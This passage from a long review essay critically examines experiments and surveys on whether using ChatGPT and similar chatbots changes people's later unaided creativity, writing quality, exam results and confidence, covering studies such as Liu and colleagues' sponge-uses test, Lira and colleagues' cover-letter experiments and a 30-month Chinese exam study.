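| Object uses, average of days 2 to 6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Object uses, day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Object uses, a month later | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Product proposals, day 1 | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Product proposals, average of days 2 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Product proposals, day 7 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

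Most of the similarity disappeared when ChatGPT was taken away. On day 7 the gap was about a quarter of its average size during the assisted days on the object task, and about a fifth on the product task. A month later the gap on the object task was 0.06, twice its size on day 7. A habit picked up from ChatGPT should weaken after a month without the experiment's help, so the increase needs another explanation. Some students may have kept using ChatGPT on their own, or the result may depend on the object used in the task.

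The length of the lists could also explain part of the gap in similarity. The comparison seems to treat each student's whole list as one text, and longer texts tend to get more similar embeddings. A month later, the ChatGPT group's lists covered about 26% more kinds of use than the control group's. On day 7, when the lists were about equally long, the gap in similarity was only half as large.

Answers in the ChatGPT group also shared more strings of characters. On day 7 the overlap was 3.74 against 2.76 on the object task (36% higher) and 75.28 against 54.74 on the product task (38% higher). The number of uses cannot explain the gap on the object task. But after five days of reading ChatGPT's full sentences, people may have phrased their own ideas at greater length, and longer texts share more strings. Dividing the overlap by the length of the answers would have shown whether length explains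 the gaps.

The paper's third measure is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues flattened the embeddings into two-dimensional maps and measured how widely each group's answers were scattered. They write that the ChatGPT group's answers were more tightly clustered, and still were on day 7 and a month later. Their table supports this for the sponge lists, but on the object task the two groups' scatter was almost identical on day 7. On the product task, one measure of scatter was higher for the ChatGPT group on all seven days, including the days its members used ChatGPT. By another measure, the ChatGPT group's scatter was half the control group's on day 1, before anyone had used ChatGPT. A measure that can differ by a factor of two between equivalent groups can't reliably detect a small lasting effect.

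Statistical significance may also be overstated. A group of 31 students yields 465 pairs of answers, but one student with a very conventional list affects 30 of them. A test that treats the pairs as independent will find small gaps significant too often, and the paper does not explain whether its test allowed for this.

Liu and colleagues also write that the students kept producing AI-like answers after they stopped using ChatGPT. Their measures can't show this because they compare students with one another. The students' lists might have become more alike because everyone had spent a week settling into the same way of answering. Comparing the sponge lists with ChatGPT's own lists about sponges would test the claim directly.

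The few studies of carry-over in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis point in the same direction. De Rooij and Biskjaer described a potential "rub-off" effect to Dolan, but stressed that their findings don't show that using AI reduces creativity. In their abstract, they write only that homogenisation "may persist", which seems about right given how few studies have tested it.

### The "creativity scar"

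The experiment became famous for a conclusion it does not support. Pulse Nigeria's *Using ChatGPT Could Permanently Damage Your Creativity, New Study Claims* (2026) is a typical example. The article itself reports that the students' ideas remained more similar, but that their scores only dropped back to baseline, which is not permanent damage. Baskan's *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?* describes the viral version as the claim that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the previous six months might have suffered permanent creative damage. Baskan correctly objects that the study does not seem to show this.

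Liu and colleagues contributed to the confusion by writing in their abstract that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run" and warning of skill degradation in their discussion. But their longest delay was a month, and the test at that point used a single object. The former ChatGPT users scored no worse on it than the control group.

A more specific claim is that using AI leaves a "creativity scar". Ghauri (2026) writes in *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop* that researchers analysed 419,000 academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that people who used AI published more, and in higher-ranked journals. When the researchers removed the AI, Ghauri writes, creativity fell below its earlier level.

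These two findings need different kinds of evidence. Published papers can show whether output rose and whether papers became more alike, but they can't show how creative academics would be without ChatGPT, because nobody took it away from them. Showing a fall below baseline requires testing people before they use AI and again after they stop, with a control group. Liu and colleagues ran such a test in their 2024 paper, which includes no analysis of academic papers, and found no fall below the control group. They did find that people's ideas stay somewhat more alike, so "scar" would be accurate if it meant only that, though the finding still needs confirming.

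### Ready-made ideas and coaching

Kumar and colleagues ran two larger and much shorter experiments, with 460 and 640 people recruited online in the US and UK. Everyone did three rounds of a task, played the computer game Snake for a minute as a distraction, and then did the same kind of task without AI. In the first three rounds of each experiment, one group had no AI, one saw ready-made answers from GPT-4o, and one saw advice from GPT-4o meant to help them find their own answers.

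In the experiment on object uses, the ready-made help was a list of seven uses. The advice was a list of seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that prompts people to substitute, combine or adapt parts of an object.

People who saw GPT-4o's ideas submitted ideas that were no more original than those of people without AI. GPT-4o's ideas scored 3.25 for originality on a scale from 1 to 5, almost half a point more than the average idea from the people who saw them. These people could have copied all seven of GPT-4o's ideas in each round, but they submitted just over five ideas per round. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have failed to see how good the AI's ideas were, or may have wanted to think of their own.

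In the final round, everyone worked alone on a new object. People who had seen ready-made ideas were about as original as those who had never had AI, but people who had seen strategies were less original than those who had never had AI (p = 0.009). The strategy group listed just as many ideas, but each person's ideas were more alike (p = 0.017). This may be because they kept applying what they had learned from the AI. For example, someone who had practised combining a shoe with other things might then combine a bottle with the same things.

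Kumar and colleagues call this a persistent homogenisation effect, but the result with a p-value of 0.017 concerns how varied each person's own ideas were. The three groups did not differ significantly in how similar different people's ideas were during the first three rounds. The paper reports that the coached people's ideas were more alike as a group in the final round, but gives no statistical test for it. With no clear earlier difference, it is hard to see how one could have persisted.

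The experiment on word puzzles gave a similar result. It used the remote associates test, with a minute for each puzzle. GPT-4o either gave the answer or suggested words associated with each of the three clues, leaving people to find the connection. People who got answers did much better in the first three rounds. Everyone did the two final puzzles alone. On these, people who had received answers did about as well as people who had never had AI (p = 0.68), while people who had received hints were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than that never-AI group (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

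The published interval is probably a little too narrow. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis treated each person's two answers as independent, although someone who solves one puzzle is more likely to solve the other. Correcting for this would probably not make the interval include zero.

The experiments don't establish that coaching is worse for people than giving them answers. The difference between people who were coached and those who got ready-made help was not significant for either the object uses (p = 0.126) or the puzzles (p = 0.064). There is stronger evidence that this kind of coaching was worse than no AI at all.

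It is also unclear why the coaching did harm. The hints were longer than the answers and appeared one character at a time, so coached people had more to read in the same few minutes and may have been more tired by the final round. They may also have come to depend on the prompts, or the extra words may have interfered with the sudden insight that these puzzles usually require. Kumar and colleagues mention all of these possibilities. Testing people again a week later would help separate them, since the tiredness would be gone by then but a bad habit might remain.

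The results don't fit the cognitive offloading argument very well. If that argument were right, people who receive finished answers should lose the most, because they hand over the most thinking. In the puzzle experiment, these people handed over the whole task three times and were not measurably worse afterwards, but three one-minute puzzles are very little to hand over. In the experiment on object uses, people did not use all the ideas they saw, whereas 91% of the people with an assistant in Jo and Raghavan's story experiment asked for a complete draft. The puzzle and object-use experiments were short, and neither shows what would happen to someone who let a chatbot plan all of their stories for a year.

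### Which of the four outcomes?

The table sorts these results by the four possible outcomes of Mira's term with a chatbot: no lasting gain or loss, forgone learning, erosion, and more learning than without AI.

| Experiment and type of help | Later result, compared with people who never had AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: ChatGPT for five days, object uses and products | About the same or slightly better, a day and a month later | No lasting gain or loss |
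| Kumar and colleagues: ready-made object uses | About the same, a minute later | No lasting gain or loss |
| Kumar and colleagues: ready-made puzzle answers | About the same, a minute later | No lasting gain or loss |
| Kumar and colleagues: strategies for object uses | Less original, a minute later | Foregone learning or erosion |
| Kumar and colleagues: hints for puzzles | 10.6 points less accurate, a minute later | Foregone learning or erosion |

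Random assignment makes it likely that the groups in the coaching study started out equal, but nobody tested the participants' unaided ability before the help began. The results could therefore mean that the coached people got worse, or that they stayed the same while those without AI improved over three rounds of practice.

A third possibility, that the coached people were tired or distracted but had not lost any ability, seems more likely than either. The puzzle experiment took about ten minutes and the one on object uses about twelve, which is hardly long enough to lose an ability someone has had since childhood. The coached people might have scored normally the next morning. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is less open to this problem, because the students took their unaided test the day after they last used ChatGPT.

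None of the results show people learning more than they would have without AI. The closest is the longer sponge lists from students who had used ChatGPT. The only people who did clearly worse afterwards had received coaching, which teachers might consider the safest kind of help. This doesn't mean all AI coaching is harmful, because the coach in these experiments gave standard lists without responding to what people wrote. A human tutor who did the same would probably not help much either.

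### Stories and poems

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lists and puzzles. Researchers have rarely tested unaided fiction or poetry after AI use, and neither Doshi and Hauser nor Hosanagar and Ahn did so. The best-known study of what happens when writers lose ChatGPT used essays, and only 18 people took part in that stage, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

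In *A New Muse*, Bushnell and Harrison (2025) studied how ChatGPT affected the creativity of students in online creative writing courses at Oregon State University, and whether extra support made a difference. They compared the same students under different conditions, which is a sensible way to study assisted writing because students differ enormously in how well they write. This design is less suitable for detecting lasting effects.

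Suppose half of a class of 40 writes one story alone in week 3 and another with ChatGPT in week 6, and the other half does the reverse. The stories written alone average 50 marks in week 3 and 52 in week 6. The students who wrote alone in week 6 had already used ChatGPT, but they had also had three more weeks of teaching, so the two-mark difference doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed their writing. The course might have added five marks and ChatGPT taken away three, or the course might have added nothing and ChatGPT two. A third group that wrote alone both times would show the effect of the course without ChatGPT. If that group averaged 55 in week 6, the students who had used ChatGPT would have learned less than they could have.

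Without results of this kind, the experiments on lists are the best available guide, but they may understate or overstate the lasting effects on creative writing. Listing uses for a sponge takes almost no training, so the students had little to learn or lose in five days. Plotting a story, cutting a scene or noticing that a line of dialogue sounds false takes years to learn. Someone who hands these tasks to a chatbot early might miss a great deal that a three-minute test would never reveal. On the other hand, a student who works on a single story for weeks has many more chances to notice and abandon a formula picked up from a chatbot than a person with two minutes to think about a bottle.

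## Can practising with AI improve unaided writing?

Practising with AI can improve unaided writing, at least for cover letters. In three experiments with more than 7,000 people, Lira and colleagues found that those who practised with an AI tool later scored higher on letters they wrote without it than people who had practised alone, searched Google or received feedback from professional editors. In the experiments on lists and puzzles, by contrast, nobody clearly learned more with AI than without it.

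The evidence on essays and schoolwork is more mixed. Undergraduates who could use ChatGPT while studying wrote somewhat better essays without it a week later, but Chinese secondary pupils who started using AI did much worse in closed-book exams. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the AI showed people something they could learn from or did work they would have learned from doing themselves.

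### Four minutes with a cover letter

Lira and colleagues recruited 2,238 people online for their first experiment. Everyone spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, then read a short lesson on five rules for professional writing. The rules were to use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use only as much formatting as needed, and make it easy to respond.

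Lira and colleagues then randomly assigned people to three groups. The first rewrote another bad letter with an AI tool that instantly applied the five rules, the second rewrote it without the tool, and the third did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI and could not paste text. A day later, 87% of them came back for a similar test. GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each rule, and the table gives the average of the five scores.

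| Group | Before the lesson | Test without AI | Test a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 3.31 | 4.41 | 4.73 |
| Practised alone | 3.32 | 4.53 | 4.79 |
| Practised with AI | 3.32 | 5.01 | 5.34 |

People who had practised with AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, and 0.41 higher a day later. If scores follow a bell curve, the first gap means the average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The AI group also practised for slightly less time (3.73 minutes against 4.17) and reported less effort. In the AI group, 95% edited the tool's text before submitting it. Despite their higher scores, they didn't think they had learned more than the others.

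People who practised alone scored about the same as people who had not practised, and the small difference could be chance, even though GPT-4o had suggested one improvement to their practice letter. So the AI tool beat a weak alternative. Four minutes of rewriting is far less practice than the term that Mira's control group had in the earlier example, and the experiment can't show that AI would beat a writing course.

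Most of the improvement happened without any practice. People who did not practise scored 1.1 points higher on the test than before the lesson, and practising with AI added another 0.6. The lesson probably explains part of the 1.1 points, but people also had seven minutes for the test and only two for the first letter.

### What the score rewarded

Some of the five rules contributed more to the result than others. The table shows people's scores on the test they took without AI, immediately after practising.

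| Rule | Practised alone | Practised with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer words and ideas | 3.84 | 4.12 | 0.28 |
| Make reading easy | 6.03 | 6.21 | 0.18 |
| Make the text easy to navigate | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |
| Use enough formatting | 2.76 | 3.86 | 1.10 |
| Make it easy to respond | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.21 |

Formatting and navigation together account for 72% of the gain. The scoring instructions for those two rules mention headings, visuals, bold type and highlighting. Someone who sees one letter with bold labels and a bulleted list can do the same in the next, so it makes sense that a few minutes were enough. These habits wouldn't help most short stories. The gains in plain, economical wording are more relevant to fiction, but they were small.

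The score seems to measure how well people followed the rules. Two trained raters who marked 100 of the letters agreed with GPT-4o about as well as they agreed with each other. When Claude scored the letters instead, the advantage of practising with AI fell by about a quarter, from 0.38 to 0.28 standard deviations, although Lira and colleagues write that changing the model did not weaken the effects.

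They also showed pairs of letters to other people and asked which applicant they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of these comparisons, against 50% for those who had practised alone and 47% for those who hadn't practised. Practising with AI would therefore give an applicant a modest advantage.

Neither measure includes originality, so every letter could score well even if all the applicants used the same three bold headings. That matters little for one applicant's cover letter, but it means the experiments can't show whether people learned to write well in their own way or to write like the tool.

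### Looking at an example

In another experiment with 2,003 people, Lira and colleagues replaced the group that did no practice with one that only looked at an AI-written revision of the practice letter. These people could not edit the revision and were not told that AI had written it. On the test without AI, they did as well as people who had practised with the tool, and both groups outperformed those who had practised alone, by 0.37 and 0.34 standard deviations. The people who only looked at the revision had spent 2.3 minutes less than those with the tool. Among the 633 people who took a second test a day later, they still did better than those who had practised alone.

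These results support Lira and colleagues' argument for good examples better than their argument for tailoring them to each learner. The practice letter was a badly written one supplied to participants, like those everyone had already been fixing, and in the first experiment only 10% of people changed it before giving it to the tool. Most therefore saw an improved version of someone else's writing, which a textbook could also provide. An experiment with an example by a skilled human writer would show whether AI contributed anything besides speed.

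The comparison with professional editors comes closest to testing this. First, 2,997 people rewrote a letter alone. Later, some revised it with the AI tool, some with examples and tips they found on Google, and the rest with comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience. Everyone then wrote a new letter unaided.

The people who had used AI scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who had used Google, and 0.20 higher than those who had heard from an editor, on following the rules the tool was built to apply. But the people choosing whom to interview preferred the AI and editor groups' letters equally often (51% each, against 47% for the Google group). When Lira and colleagues had the tool revise the same letters the editors had worked on, readers clearly preferred the AI versions. Yet seeing these better examples didn't make people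 more likely than the editor group to get an interview with the next letter they wrote.

### Essays a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested a harder task than rewriting a cover letter. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an analytical essay about it. Half, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on the computer, and about two thirds of them used it. The other half could not use AI. A week later, nearly all the students wrote another essay without help, on a different question about the same topic.

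An LLM and people with postgraduate degrees graded the essays without being told which students had had access to AI. The table shows how much higher the students with access scored than those without it, in standard deviations.

| Students and rating | Essay with AI available | Essay alone, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with AI access: style and clarity | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Everyone with AI access: relevance to the question | 0.08 | 0.26 |
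| Everyone with AI access: overall quality | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Those who had AI do the work: overall quality | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Those who used AI for explanations: overall quality | 0.05 | 0.22 |

For the whole group with AI access, the gains in style and relevance a week later were statistically significant (p = 0.016 and 0.041), but the gain in overall quality was not. Graders gave each essay six ratings, so one of these results could be luck, although all six ratings favoured the students who had used AI.

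Those students had probably not become better writers in general. They also did better on a knowledge test a week later, and people usually write more clearly about a subject they understand. Software measurements of sentence length, syllables and vocabulary showed no clear lasting change in how they wrote. The students with AI had spent about 12% less of their time writing and 10% more reading and searching, so they probably gained mainly in knowledge. Their essays are still good evidence against the fear that slightly less writing practice would make the next essay worse.

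The last two rows of the table suggest that how students use a chatbot matters. Contractor and Reyes had an LLM label the ChatGPT conversations. Almost half of the AI users got help with understanding the topic, and about a third had ChatGPT do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays with ChatGPT and ordinary ones without it, so they had no lasting gain or loss. But those students chose to use ChatGPT that way, there were only about two dozen of them, and the 0.22 advantage of the students who asked for explanations could be chance.

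Essays by students with AI access were no more alike than those by students without it. Average similarity was 0.774 without AI and changed by 0.001 with it. Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended questions leave room for different answers, but stories are at least as open-ended, and AI ideas made stories more alike in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. More likely, the essays already had much in common because everyone writing on a topic had the same introductory article, and AI added little because fewer than a third of the students with access had ChatGPT draft any text. The result is therefore weak evidence that stories would stay varied.

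The students with AI also enjoyed the task more, by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, whereas the students who used ChatGPT for the printer exercise by Mei and colleagues enjoyed writing less. Perhaps this is because people like inventing uses for a magic printer but find it a chore to work out how carbon capture works. Writing fiction is more like the printer exercise.

### What the MIT brain recordings can show

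*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, is often cited as proof that ChatGPT damages the ability to write. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays, 18 using ChatGPT, 18 using a search engine and 18 using no tools. The participants were undergraduates, graduate students and university employees (Education Week, 2025). The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which detects electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to calculate connectivity, meaning how strongly the signals at different places were related.

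Over three sessions, the people using ChatGPT had the weakest brain connectivity overall, and the people without tools had the strongest. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing. In a fourth session, 18 returning participants swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users, now writing without help, showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues describe as a sign of "under-engagement". They call the harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt".

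Only the fourth session tested how people wrote without ChatGPT after using it, and the blogger Belshaw points out that just nine people did this. The other nine had written three essays without tools and then switched to ChatGPT, so the study had no comparison group that wrote without tools throughout.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a *Commentary on Kosmyna*, add that the fourth session reused essay questions that participants had already answered, so familiarity could have changed both the writing and the brain activity. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic had only two to four essays per group. They also found that the fourth-session results are inconsistent. In one part of the paper, the former ChatGPT users quote their essays more accurately than the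 other group, and in another part they quote them less accurately.

Their objections to the brain measures are just as serious. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so fewer significant connections don't necessarily mean less brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools. Weaker connectivity might also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation.

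The difficulty with quoting is easier to believe, but it is weak evidence about skill. People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, and someone who can't recite a sentence may still understand the argument. People who used a search engine quoted as accurately as those without tools, which is hard to square with the idea that cognitive debt grows with the amount of outside help. Stanković and colleagues conclude that the study offers no strong evidence that using an LLM harms performance itself.

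In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that LLMs make people "dumber" or to use words such as "harm" and "damage". They are partly responsible for the confusion, since the paper's abstract states that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

The finding about ownership probably applies to fiction, because people who had help with stories have reported something similar. The findings about the brain are harder to apply. According to the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, the study did not separate thinking of ideas from writing them up. That division made a considerable difference in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment with stories.

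### Thirty months of Chinese exam results

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest study of AI and schoolwork, covers a much longer period. It uses the homework and exam results of 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Almost none of the pupils used AI in September 2022, and about 80% did by June 2025. The researchers compared how each pupil's marks changed after they started using AI with how marks changed over the same months among pupils who never used it.

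Within six months, AI users' homework marks were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The effect on entrance exams built up more slowly. After two or more years of AI use, scores were 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college one.

This looks more like pupils failing to learn new material than losing skills they already had. A pupil who lets AI do the homework on a new topic never properly learns it, and monthly exams mostly test recently taught material. Entrance exams also cover material from earlier years, which pupils had learned before using AI, and this would explain why those scores fell gradually. If pupils' existing skills were eroding, they would lose marks on the old material too, and the study can't rule out that some of this happened.

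Pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and they reported their start dates from memory, although teachers told them to check when they had registered. Strömberg and colleagues answer the obvious objections well. Before the AI users started, their marks were almost identical to those of non-users and moved in parallel with them. If pupils had turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school, similarly large falls in marks should have been common among non-users, but only five non-users' marks ever fell that much over six months.

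Pupils saved only 5% to 6% of their weekly study time on the recorded homework, which seems too little to explain the loss of a fifth of their marks. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these pupils probably also used AI for smaller assignments, and learned less in class because they had not practised. The loss has shrunk from about 25% after five months of use in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

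After more than five months of AI use, 81% of pupils were finishing homework faster than even the quickest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing it. The most informative group is the users who still spent as long on homework as non-users. They got similar exam marks to non-users, and their marks before AI had been about average. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* contrasts this kind of unsupervised use with the Bank's own controlled programmes, and suggests that the losses from such use could far outweigh the programmes' gains.

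Exam marks in Chinese, the subject closest to creative writing, fell by 9%, the smallest loss in any subject. Marks fell by 17% in English, about 22% in science and mathematics, and 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography. Pupils reported using AI about as often for Chinese as for social sciences, so less use of AI doesn't explain the smaller loss. Language skills may depend less on homework, since people also read and talk outside school. The 9% figure covers the whole exam paper, so the loss in composition could be larger, or there could be none.

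### Why the results differ

Lira and colleagues expect AI to help when its better teaching outweighs the lost effort. In an invented example, a student who practises alone for 60 minutes and gains 0.1 marks per minute improves by 6 marks. If AI cuts the practice to 40 minutes but its examples double the gain per minute, the student improves by 8 marks. If AI does the exercise and the student spends 10 minutes copying it out, still gaining 0.1 marks per minute, the student improves by only 1 mark.

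The Chinese pupils who used AI learned less mainly because most of them spent far less time studying. Those who put in as much time as non-users learned about as much, so AI did not seem to make their study less productive. In the cover-letter experiment, AI users saved less than half a minute, and the practice they gave up had taught the other group almost nothing. Contractor and Reyes kept the students in a room with few other things to do, and total study time hardly changed. They warn that students who use AI to save time in ordinary life might learn less overall.

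Examples help most when the finished product shows how to make another one. A good cover letter shows all five rules in use. The answer to a mathematics problem doesn't usually show how anyone found it, which may be why the school mathematics students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot later scored 0.19 standard deviations below those who had never had one. An essay falls in between, because its structure is visible but much of its content is useful only for the question it answers. A student who had ChatGPT write about the barriers to carbon capture therefore had little to reuse for the next question.

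Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, and report that gains often came from AI acting as a coach, and losses from AI that could do the practice in the learner's place. The cover-letter experiments are a clear exception, because the finished text taught people more than practising alone and then getting a comment. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, generic coaching left people worse off than no help. These results don't support a general rule that AI should give comments and withhold answers. A finished answer can teach well if the learner studies it, and the learners in the cover-letter experiments had just read the rules that the example illustrated. Someone who pastes the answer into their homework probably won't study it.

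The length of use also matters, though nobody has isolated its effect. Lira and colleagues' participants used AI once, whereas the loss among Chinese pupils was small in the first month and took about six months to reach full size. An experiment that ended after a day might have missed it. But the Chinese pupils also differed from the cover-letter writers in age, subject and motive, and they took time to learn how to outsource their homework. Studying good examples for a year might also have quite different effects from copying them.

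### What a fiction writer could learn this way

Examples should be able to teach the parts of fiction writing that are visible on the page. If Mira writes an opening with four adjectives in every sentence, seeing a version with most of them removed could teach her more than being told to cut. She might also learn how to punctuate dialogue, enter a scene later or avoid explaining a joke. Other skills don't show in the finished text. Much of what Mira needs to learn is how to choose between plots, and a revised story shows only the plot its writer kept.

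Copying a chatbot's examples could also make a class's unaided stories more alike. Students might learn to write better dialogue but also pick up the reflective narrators that chatbots produced in *Voice Under Revision*. The cover-letter score could not have shown this similarity.

An experiment could test this with the method Lira and colleagues used. Students would write a story alone, study examples and then write another story alone, while a comparison group practised without examples. Readers would rate each story, and the researchers would measure how similar the new stories were to one another and to each student's earlier work. It would be worth including a group that sees several versions of the same paragraph by different human writers. Looking at an example worked as well as using the AI tool, so there is no obvious reason for all the examples to come from one chatbot, and students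 who see four good ways to open a story have less reason to copy any one of them.

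## What do students say, and does reliance follow low confidence?

Surveys suggest that only a minority of students use AI for stories and poems, and that most young adults in the US think AI makes people lazier. The surveys did not test students' writing, so they cannot show whether it has got worse. Du and Yu's study did not test ability either, but it tracked the same literature students' confidence for a year. Students whose confidence in their creative writing fell tended to rely more on AI when they next answered. The evidence that relying on AI lowers confidence is much weaker.

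### How many students use AI for stories?

The most useful figures come from the National Literacy Trust, a British charity that surveys pupils through their schools. In 2024, 18.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to write stories and 12.8% used it to write poems or lyrics, according to its report *Children, young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy*. These seem to be percentages of regular AI users, not of all pupils.

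The National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025) reports that 19.3% of pupils who used AI at least once a month had it turn their ideas into a story, and 20.7% asked it for feedback on their writing. Because 66.5% of pupils used AI at all, at most about 13% of all pupils were turning ideas into stories this way. The Trust had worded its question about stories differently in 2024, so it is impossible to tell whether the practice had grown.

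Pupils who enjoyed writing were more than twice as likely to get help with characters, plot or dialogue as those who did not (26.6% against 11.7%). This doesn't look like pupils avoiding a task they dislike. But pupils who enjoy writing probably also write more stories, so they have more occasions to ask for help and may not rely on it more for each story.

Among the same pupils, 58.3% of those who enjoyed writing usually added their own thoughts to the output, compared with 46.1% of those who did not enjoy it. Of all the AI users, 25.1% admitted to just copying when they used AI for homework, up from 20.9% the year before. Some pupils who copy will not admit it, so the true share may be higher.

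Use has grown since then. The National Literacy Trust's *Annual Literacy Survey* found that 79.0% of 13- to 18-year-olds used generative AI in early 2026, and 59.5% used it at least weekly. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a lower figure of 60%, from a Survation poll of 2,087 teenagers that asked about current use. In that poll, 51% had used AI for homework or coursework, compared with 29% in 2023.

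Most other surveys cover schoolwork and include little about fiction. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,054 undergraduates, in which 61% used AI in assessed work to explain concepts and 49% used it to summarise articles. In the US, more than a third of teenagers had used chatbots to edit their own writing, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). That survey did not cover whether they had used chatbots to write whole essays, but nearly 60% said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often".

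*AI is changing how students learn* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a survey of 1,000 American college students in which most used AI to get quick answers with little effort. Students whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were more likely to use AI to clarify ideas and build skills. The encouragement may have had less effect than this comparison suggests, because those students may already have been more serious about learning or may have chosen courses with such professors.

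### Do they think it harms them?

In October 2025, Lira and colleagues worked with the polling company Gallup to survey 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 about AI. Writing was the second most common use of AI in the previous month (45%), behind using it in place of Google (64%). Most agreed that AI makes people lazier (79%) and less smart (63%), and that it makes them learn less (62%).

People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the percentages appear to include everyone who slightly agreed. The average answer on learning was only 0.34 standard deviations from neutral, which suggests many people held the view mildly. The average on laziness was 0.66 standard deviations from neutral.

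The questions were also about "people", so respondents may have been thinking of others. In February 2026, 5,119 US adults answered a question about their own creativity for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The table shows their answers by age, in percentages. The last column excludes people who do not use chatbots.

| Age | Chatbots help my creativity | Hurt it | Neither | Don't use them | Share of users who say "hurt" |
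|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 34 | 31 |
| 30 to 49 | 27 | 14 | 20 | 39 | 23 |
| 50 to 64 | 20 | 7 | 15 | 58 | 17 |
| 65 and over | 10 | 2 | 11 | 77 | 9 |

Adults under 30 were almost evenly split on whether chatbots help or hurt, and young users were more likely than older ones to think that chatbots hurt their creativity. Still, only a minority of young users thought so, a far smaller share than the 63% in the Gallup survey who thought that AI makes people less smart. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but people often worry more about a technology's effect on others than on themselves.

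In the National Literacy Trust's 2025 survey of British pupils, 50.8% felt that AI helped them learn or understand things when no parent or teacher was around, but only 15.5% felt more independent when they used it for reading or writing. The charity reads too much into the second figure when it takes it as a sign of a greater sense of reliance, because a pupil who doesn't feel more independent may feel as independent as before. Among their teachers, 65.2% agreed that AI could model good writing, but 43.1% thought it would harm young people's writing skills overall.

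The National Literacy Trust's *Our latest research reveals slight upturn in children's writing engagement* (2026) reports that the share of 8- to 18-year-olds who enjoyed writing in their free time rose from 26.6% in 2025 to 28.7% in 2026, and the share who wrote something every day rose from 10.4% to 11.9%. If AI were putting pupils off writing, their enjoyment should have fallen as more of them used it. This is weak evidence, since many things affect how children feel about writing, and enjoyment in 2025 was at its lowest in 15 years. Students in the printer experiment by Mei and colleagues enjoyed writing less after using ChatGPT, but that was one short task.

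### Which comes first, low confidence or reliance?

If a survey finds that students who rely heavily on AI have little confidence in their own writing, there are two obvious explanations. One is that cognitive offloading lowers their confidence. People become confident writers mainly by finishing pieces of writing themselves, so a student who lets a chatbot come up with the plot and the opening line has fewer successes to draw on. Du and Yu call this the erosion account, though it describes a loss of confidence, not skill.

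The other explanation, which Du and Yu call compensation, is that low confidence leads to reliance. It comes from researchers who study heavy internet use and argue that people often turn to technology to cope with a problem they already have. A student whose story has just been harshly criticised in a workshop, for example, may dread facing a blank page again and use a chatbot to avoid it.

If relying on AI lowers students' confidence, a creative writing course should limit its use so that students succeed through their own work. But if low confidence leads students to rely on AI, banning it removes a way of coping without addressing the low confidence.

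Comparisons between people do not clearly support the idea that people use AI to compensate for low confidence. YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) polled 1,147 US adults in August 2025 and found that 60% never used AI to write, a share that varied little with how good people thought their writing was. By the following year the share had fallen to 51%, and YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* describes AI users as mostly not the least confident writers. But unconfident adults may avoid writing altogether, while confident ones who write all day may use AI to save time. Testing whether people rely on AI more when their confidence drops requires asking the same people more than once.

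### A year with 387 literature students

Du and Yu recruited 390 undergraduates in Chinese language and literature at three universities in eastern China and removed three who had evidently answered carelessly. They asked the remaining 387 the same questions in February, April, September and November 2025, and 298 completed all four rounds. Students who dropped out had started with about the same scores as those who stayed.

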